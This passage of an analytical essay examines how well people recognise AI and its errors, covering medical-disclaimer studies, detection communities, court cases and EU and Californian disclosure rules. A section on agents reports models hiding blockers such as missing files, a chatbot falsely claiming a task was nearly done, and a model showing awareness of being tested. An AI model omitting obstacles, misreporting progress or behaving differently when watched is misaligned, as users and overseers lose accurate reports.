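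Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% of answers in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't match their results for individual models, because Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Averaging the four 2025 models gives about 10%, so disclaimers on images became less common, but the decline was smaller than reported.

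In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues found far more cautionary language than Sharma and colleagues did, because they also counted advice to see a doctor. Sharma and colleagues had excluded such advice because it doesn't describe the model's own limits. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues gave four models 227 questions from real patients in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a professional. The advice was more insistent when the symptoms were more urgent. Grok 3, which had produced no disclaimers in the earlier test, told people plainly or urgently to seek medical help in 89% of its answers.

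The studies also used different questions. Reis and colleagues kept only questions from people with undiagnosed symptoms who had not yet seen anyone about them, for whom "see a doctor" is an obvious reply. Sharma and colleagues also included questions about drug interactions and test results.

*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 test of ten chatbots on low back pain, which again counted how often they advised users to consult a doctor. The advice appeared in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers about medical images. The image test used just five cases, which the researchers had picked to be difficult. The chatbots did badly on these cases, so they gave the advice less often where users needed it more.

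How often a model adds a disclaimer may depend as much on the wording of the question as on the model. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o included an explicit disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers about hip X-rays of children with cerebral palsy. In Sharma and colleagues' test of chest X-rays, the rate for versions of GPT-4o had fallen to 1–2% by late 2024. A team that tried a few prompts could easily misjudge how often its product warns people.

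### Why developers might have dropped them

Sharma and colleagues could not see how companies had changed their models, so any explanation is partly guesswork. One possibility is that models became more accurate and seemed to need disclaimers less. Among the models that interpreted images, the more accurate ones included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models tend to be more accurate, so anything else that reduced disclaimers over the same years would produce the same pattern. Accuracy also can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medicines, since few people would have considered it a safe source on drug interactions.

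Companies may instead have assumed that users already knew what the disclaimers said. The Google survey makes that assumption reasonable for general awareness, although most of the decline in disclaimers came before the survey. General awareness does not show that users can recognise a wrong dose. If developers removed disclaimers for this reason, they may have confused awareness with the ability to recognise errors, but no developers were asked about their reasons in any of these studies.

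The third explanation is commercial. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, published in MIT Technology Review, Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, says that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false medical advice and so use the product more. Pataranutaporn adds that the companies "are hoping that people will be rational and use this responsibly". That would be an overestimate of users, and it would suit the companies because it leaves users responsible for judging the advice. But this is an outsider's reading of the companies' motives. Competition alone can't explain the missing disclaimers, since Google faced the same competition and its models kept more of them.

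The disclaimers may also have disappeared without anyone deciding to remove them. Sharma and colleagues suggest that models may tend towards fluent, engaging conversation and leave out disclaimers unless developers specifically require them. The companies may also have been relying on a notice elsewhere on the screen. The researchers used programming interfaces, which don't return the footer that a chatbot's website might display below the answer. On this evidence, either a commercial motive or an unplanned side effect of training could plausibly explain the missing disclaimers, even if developers did not misjudge their users.

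Losing these disclaimers may matter less than it seems, because they were a poor guide to which answers were dangerous. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested the two models on ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no relationship between how often its answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. However, Reis and colleagues cite a study in which people who heard a disclaimer were more likely to contact a health professional, which a disclaimer can prompt without helping anyone identify the error.

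### Problems that leave no sign

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, can also fail to report problems. OpenAI announced two models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two of its tests, these models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's document on the models' safety tests, covers this under "Blocker Deception". OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

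Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise sales from 12 regional offices, and one office's file is missing. The agent writes a clear and accurate summary of the other 11 and doesn't mention the twelfth. The manager could notice the omission if the total looked too low or the summary listed the offices by name, but otherwise couldn't detect it from the text.

If a report with a hidden gap looks just like a complete one, being more alert won't help readers tell them apart, because they will doubt both kinds equally often. Suppose 10 out of 100 reports have such a gap. A manager who doubts one report in five will, on average, doubt two of the incomplete reports and 18 of the complete ones. Doubting twice as many would catch four of the incomplete reports, but the manager would also doubt 36 complete ones.

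The manager could count the files in the folder, but would have to think of it, and checking everything this way would repeat much of the work the agent was supposed to save. The developer can detect the problem more easily, because the agent's records may include a failed attempt to open a file. The product could put that failure at the top of the report. Testers who removed the file themselves will see the gap immediately, so they are poor judges of whether a customer would.

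A business owner in Beacock and colleagues' study asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. The chatbot told her several times that it was nearly finished, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She could see that she had no presentation, but if the chatbot had delivered one and left out a section without telling her, she might not have noticed until she was in front of the investors.

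OpenAI's tests measured what the models reported, not what users noticed. The rate of omissions may also differ in ordinary use. According to the system card, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time. If a model reported obstacles more carefully when it suspected a test, the results would understate the problem.

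### A community that judges together

On r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community, people decide together whether pictures, videos and sound clips are AI-generated. Some users post items because they want help, while others know the answer and challenge the community to guess it. After 12 hours, a bot estimates the community's overall opinion from the comments. For challenges, it also asks the person who posted the item for the answer and publishes it.

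Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, scored 285 of these challenges from the year to April 2026. The community was right about 72.3% of them. It recognised 95 of the 119 AI items (80%) but mistook 55 of the 166 real ones (33%) for AI. At those rates, if only 10% of items came from AI, about 21% of the items the community labelled as AI would be AI, similar to the figure for individuals who judged voices and video in experiments.

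Over the year, the odds that the community would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month. The community also seemed to get better at recognising AI items, though that trend fell just short of statistical significance, and its overall accuracy did not reliably change. Like listeners in the online speech game, people appear to have become more suspicious but no better at telling real items from AI ones.

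About 70% of the comments that gave reasons mentioned things the commenter could see or hear, such as lighting, anatomy or visual flaws. Only 4% traced the item to its source, which can be much stronger evidence. The bot's summaries of the discussions mentioned sources about four times as often as the comments did. In a group, one member who finds the original photograph can correct everyone else, but a person scrolling alone has to search for it themselves.

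These scores depend on the word of the person who posted the item, who can be mistaken or lie. A wrong label makes a correct judgement look like an error, or an error look correct. Many posters never give the answer. Elmas could score only 285 of the 898 challenges, since the rest lacked an answer, enough comments, or both. If the community was right about half of the others, its overall accuracy would be about 57%, and if it was right about 90% of them, about 84%. The requests for help are closer to what users face in everyday life, but nobody supplies an answer for those.

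Members of r/RealOrAI have also chosen to spend time judging what is AI-generated, so their accuracy doesn't show how often ordinary users would wonder whether an item was real.

### Accusations in book reviews

Book reviewers who mention AI usually do so unprompted. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) studied 863 one- to three-star reviews of Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model flagged 38 reviews (4.4%) as suspecting that AI had written the book, but two of those made no such claim. The flagged share was 35.1% for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category.

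Some reviewers gave concrete evidence, such as one who said that a herbal guide's author didn't exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. Others pointed to style or shallow content, and seven of the 36 genuine accusations came with no evidence. Two accusations were certainly wrong, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. Those reviewers seem to have used "AI-generated" to mean dull or formulaic.

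The 4.4% figure doesn't measure how many readers recognise AI writing, because nobody knows which of the books contain any. If every accusation was correct, reviewers noticed 88% of the time if 5% of the reviews were of AI-written books, but only about 9% of the time if half were. The true rate could be lower if some accusations were false, or higher if some reviewers noticed but didn't mention it. Dibia also collected mainly the critical reviews that other customers had voted most helpful, so the figure mostly leaves out satisfied readers who never suspected anything.

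Researchers could estimate how often readers mistake human writing for AI writing by checking what share of recent reviews accuse books published before November 2022 of being written with ChatGPT, which had not yet been released. To measure how often readers correctly recognise AI-written books, they would need books whose authors had admitted using AI or kept records of it. A bookseller would need the same information to learn whether its customers recognise such books, and couldn't find out by counting complaints.

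## Incidents and legal rules that depend on what users recognise

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It often played a psychotherapist, picking out keywords and turning people's statements into questions. According to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, Weizenbaum hoped that ELIZA would weaken people's growing attachment to machines. Instead, some people sat at the terminal for hours, and others refused to let him record their conversations because they considered them private.

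The University of St Andrews lecture slide *Joseph Weizenbaum* lists three reactions to the ELIZA program that shocked Weizenbaum. People wanted to talk to it in private, therapists suggested using automated therapy programs, and people believed that ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language.

Only part of this concerns whether people recognised that they were using a program. An MIT professor quoted by Invention & Technology was amazed by how far people "did not understand they were talking to a computer". But the therapists must have known that ELIZA was a program, and they misjudged how much it could do. Wanting privacy with ELIZA doesn't show that a user mistook it for a person either, since some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human.

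Weizenbaum's surprise looks like the curse of knowledge. He had written ELIZA's rules, so he could hardly mistake its replies for understanding, and he may have expected that other people wouldn't either. But he may only have hoped this, not predicted it. The story includes no forecast and no count of how many people were fooled, so it can't be used to calculate the gap between predicted and actual recognition.

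### Wrong answers in court

Legal cases usually record more about what a company displayed and what the user did. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in British Columbia, the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about discounts for bereaved travellers. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Air Canada argued the chatbot was a separate entity, but the tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the misleading information.

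The passenger could have found the error by comparing the chatbot's answer with another page of the same website, but few customers would think to do that. The case shows that one user failed to recognise an error, but not how many other passengers received wrong answers or how many of them noticed. It also doesn't show whether the chatbot's designers had expected passengers to check, because lawyers prepare a company's defence after something has gone wrong.

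Courts have been stricter with lawyers who submit citations that an AI invented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York imposed sanctions in June 2023. In *Zhang v. Chen* (2024), a Canadian court ordered a lawyer to pay costs and audit all their files after citations invented by ChatGPT appeared in a child custody dispute. In *Ko v. Li* (2025), an Ontario judge ordered a lawyer to explain why the court should not find them in contempt. Blanchard and colleagues say that courts have treated such citations as lawyers' failures to check their work, not as excusable tool errors.

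The lawyers' training did not protect them. Lawyers know how to look up a case, so these lawyers probably failed to check rather than checked and missed the error. A passenger has no such training and no professional duty to check, so a developer whose chatbot serves both kinds of user can't assume that they will notice the same errors.

A public database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations worldwide by 14 May 2026. That is too many to blame on a handful of careless people, but it doesn't show how often people miss invented citations, because the database doesn't count all the AI-assisted documents people filed. The listed cases would be about one in 700 filings if people had filed a million such documents, and about one in 7,000 if they had filed ten million. The database also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. The total could rise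 because lawyers check less, more of them use AI, or judges look harder.

### A user who caught the error

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the user recognised the error, which helped OpenAI win. In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. According to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), published by AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full document, it replied that it could not access the internet or read documents.

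Riehl tried the link twice more. ChatGPT eventually produced a summary that falsely said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. When Riehl asked for news reports, ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the lawsuit was filed. OpenAI had also shown Riehl repeated warnings about mistakes, and its terms told users to evaluate output for accuracy.

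According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl found the accusation suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Riehl was on the foundation's board and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Very few users would have been better placed to catch this mistake, so the case doesn't show that the warnings alerted Riehl.

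Walters sued OpenAI for libel. In a brief reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), Walters compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who, before telling a story, admits that it may not be true. Walters argued that "a liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should not be enough to avoid liability.

In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. One was that "a reasonable user like Riehl", who had seen the warnings and knew that ChatGPT invented things, would not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. The others were that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and had no damages to recover.

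That is a fair description of Riehl but not of chatbot users in general, since many of Yazan and colleagues' participants never checked. Cason's reasoning would have been much harder to apply if ChatGPT had given the same accusation to a newcomer who believed it.

According to the AEI article, the ruling is welcome because it encourages AI companies to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists to check what AI tells them. But if a company gets legal protection for displaying a warning, it has little reason to find out whether the warning works. The post on Goldman's blog points out that if such disclaimers are always enough, nobody can win a case of this kind. It also describes the lawsuit as so weak that it offers other courts only limited guidance.

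This legal protection may not last. Tedone (2026) argues in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that as people trust AI more, they will be more likely to accept its output as fact despite any disclaimer. Courts would then find it harder to assume that a reasonable user doubts what a chatbot says. A company that made its chatbot more accurate could therefore face more legal risk from each remaining mistake.

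Advertising can also weaken a disclaimer, so a company that promotes its AI's answers as dependable has less reason to expect small print to make users doubt them. Blanchard and colleagues note that the organisation warning users about its AI is often the one promoting it as reliable. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. DoNotPay received a $193,000 penalty for claiming, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

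Cases like *Walters* give developers a reason to argue that users recognise errors easily, whether or not the developers believe it. An argument that succeeds in court is therefore weak evidence of what the product's designers expected.

### The EU's exemption for obvious AI

Some laws require companies to predict whether users will recognise AI. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers (companies that develop AI systems, or have them developed, and offer them under their own name) to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with AI. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 50*, makes an exception where this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and context.

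To use the exemption, a provider has to predict how well people will recognise its product as AI without a notice. The curse of knowledge could lead the provider to overestimate this.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make the exemption much narrower than it first appears. A provider must "assess and demonstrate" that the interaction is obviously artificial. It should first identify who is likely to encounter the system, including people the system wasn't designed for, and then consider what an average member of that audience would notice. The exemption should apply only if that person would have "almost no doubt".

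The guidelines also warn that people can know about chatbots without recognising one when they meet it, just as they can know that AI makes mistakes without noticing them.

The examples show that few consumer products would qualify for the exemption. It covers coding assistants available only to professional developers, diagnostic tools for trained health professionals, and computer-controlled characters in single-player games. It doesn't cover robot pets that closely resemble real animals, or help-desk chatbots whose replies users might mistake for a person's. The Commission says that providers can't rely on the exemption if the general public can use a system and vulnerable people, such as children or the elderly, would find it less obvious that they are interacting with AI.

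This last rule arguably goes further than Article 50(1), which refers to a reasonably well-informed person. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, so a provider that thinks its public chatbot is obviously artificial could still argue that in court.

A test based on an average person can also overlook a large minority. If a million people use a chatbot and 80% realise at once that it is AI, the average user has recognised it but 200,000 people have not. Requiring "almost no doubt" helps less than it seems to, because it sets how sure the average person must be, not how many people must be sure.

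Even a modest bias could affect the decision. Suppose that a provider treats an interaction as obvious if at least 90% of users would recognise it, and that an unbiased estimate would be 85%. With the weight of 0.40 calculated from the picture-change experiment, knowing the answer would raise the estimate to 91%. The provider would honestly conclude that it didn't need a notice. (The 90% threshold is invented, since the Commission gives no percentage.)

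The Commission lists factors for providers to consider, such as how human a voice sounds, whether a chatbot's profile picture shows a person, and how much the audience knows about AI. But its guidance on the exemption doesn't tell providers to test any of this with users. A team could therefore consider every factor without finding out whether its initial guess about what users recognise was right.

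The guidelines are more helpful about the wording of notices. They say that calling a chatbot an "assistant" is too ambiguous to count as disclosure, and that "this system uses LLMs" is not enough either. Both phrases would make it clear to a developer that a product is AI, but some users have never heard of an LLM (a large language model), and many human employees are assistants.

Providers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). A notice costs very little by comparison, so a cautious provider will probably show one even if it thinks everybody already knows they are dealing with AI. The notice would then not be evidence of how well the provider expects users to recognise AI.

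The rule applies to products already on sale before August. Older systems had a transition period only for the separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, and this period ended on 2 December 2026. The Commission approved the content of its guidelines in July, and its website now describes them as adopted.

Article 50(1) does nothing directly about error recognition. Claude's false summary of Illingworth's paper would have complied with it.

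### California's reasonable-person test

California has a similar test for companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a company to give clear notice that its chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking it was. The law firm ZwillGen says this requirement mimics rules in several American states and the EU.

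Both rules depend on what an ordinary person would recognise, but they treat doubtful cases differently. The EU requires a notice unless the interaction is obviously artificial, whereas California requires one only if a reasonable person would be misled. A company unsure what users will think should therefore show a notice in the EU, but might decide it doesn't need one in California.

For users whom the company knows to be minors, the California law requires disclosure regardless of what they would recognise. By default, the company must also remind them at least every three hours of continued use to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The rules, as California first enacted them, compare with the EU's as follows:

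| Rule | What the company must predict | What it must do if recognition is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Whether the interaction is obviously artificial to an average member of the audience | Give a notice |
| California, general rule | Whether a reasonable person would be misled | Possibly nothing, unless a reasonable person would in fact be misled |
| California, known minors | Nothing about recognition | Give a notice and repeat it |

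The rule for minors doesn't require the company to guess what users recognise, but the company still has to know who is a minor. A 15-year-old who has told the company nothing about their age may be protected only by the general rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026), a law on companion chatbots and children's safety, amended the section containing these notice rules in September 2026.

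Anyone injured by a violation of the 2025 law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If a company wrongly decided that no reasonable person would be misled, and 10,000 users each proved an injury from one violation, it would owe at least $10 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says this right to sue has drawn attention because the claims could be large. As in the EU, a company may therefore show everyone a notice, whatever it expects them to recognise.

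The California law doesn't cover chatbots used only for customer service, so Cursor's support bot "Sam" would fall outside it. The law is mainly about emotional dependence and the safety of minors, and customers are unlikely to become attached to a support bot. The exemption is strange if the aim is to prevent confusion, because someone emailing a company's support team has more reason to expect a person than someone who has signed up for an AI companion. Article 50(1) does cover AI that answers customers directly by email.

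The reasonable person in these laws is also different from the reasonable user in *Walters*. Cason considered someone with Riehl's experience who had seen the same warnings. A provider in the EU has to consider everyone it can reasonably expect to use its product, including people who know far less. A provider could therefore defeat a libel claim because the user in that case was well informed, and still have to add a notice to much the same chatbot because its average user isn't.

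### Notices for everyone or only when needed

A law that requires a notice in every case doesn't depend on a developer's guess about what users recognise. Regulators can enforce it easily because they only have to check whether the notice is there. It also informs people who are less observant than average. In the example of the million users, the 200,000 who didn't realise they were talking to AI would at least have had a chance to find out.

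The main drawback is that people may stop reading notices that rarely contain anything new. The Commission calls this "banner blindness". Suppose somebody uses 20 AI products in a week and would mistake only one for a person. If all 20 display a notice, 19 are unnecessary, and the user may have stopped reading them by the time the useful one appears. If the other 19 were exempt, the useful notice would stand out.

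This argument assumes that companies can tell which products confuse users. If developers overestimate how well users recognise AI, they may leave out a notice that users need. Users who expect notices might also take a missing one as a sign that they are talking to a person, much as labelling only some AI images on a platform may make the others look real. They could then confide in a machine or follow its advice in the belief that it was human, which is worse than spending a moment on a needless notice.

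That makes a single notice at the start a sensible default. The case for repeating it is weaker when almost everyone already knows what it says, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial. The Commission similarly expects one prominent notice before the first interaction to be enough in most cases, with reminders in riskier ones, such as health advice, AI companions and conversations with children.

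The Commission also says that a system must identify itself whenever a user asks whether it is an AI, or when the conversation suggests that the user is confused about this. This rule has the advantage of relying on what the user does rather than on what the developer predicted. But it won't reach everyone, because a person who is certain they are talking to a human has no reason to ask and may say nothing that reveals the mistake.

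Regulators could keep the exemption without relying on a guess if they accepted only evidence from people in the likely audience who had used the product without a notice. If none of 300 such people had mistaken it for a person, the true share would very probably be below 1%. If 15 had, the provider could expect about 50,000 of every million users to make the same mistake, and it should show the notice. The provider would need to test groups such as older people separately.
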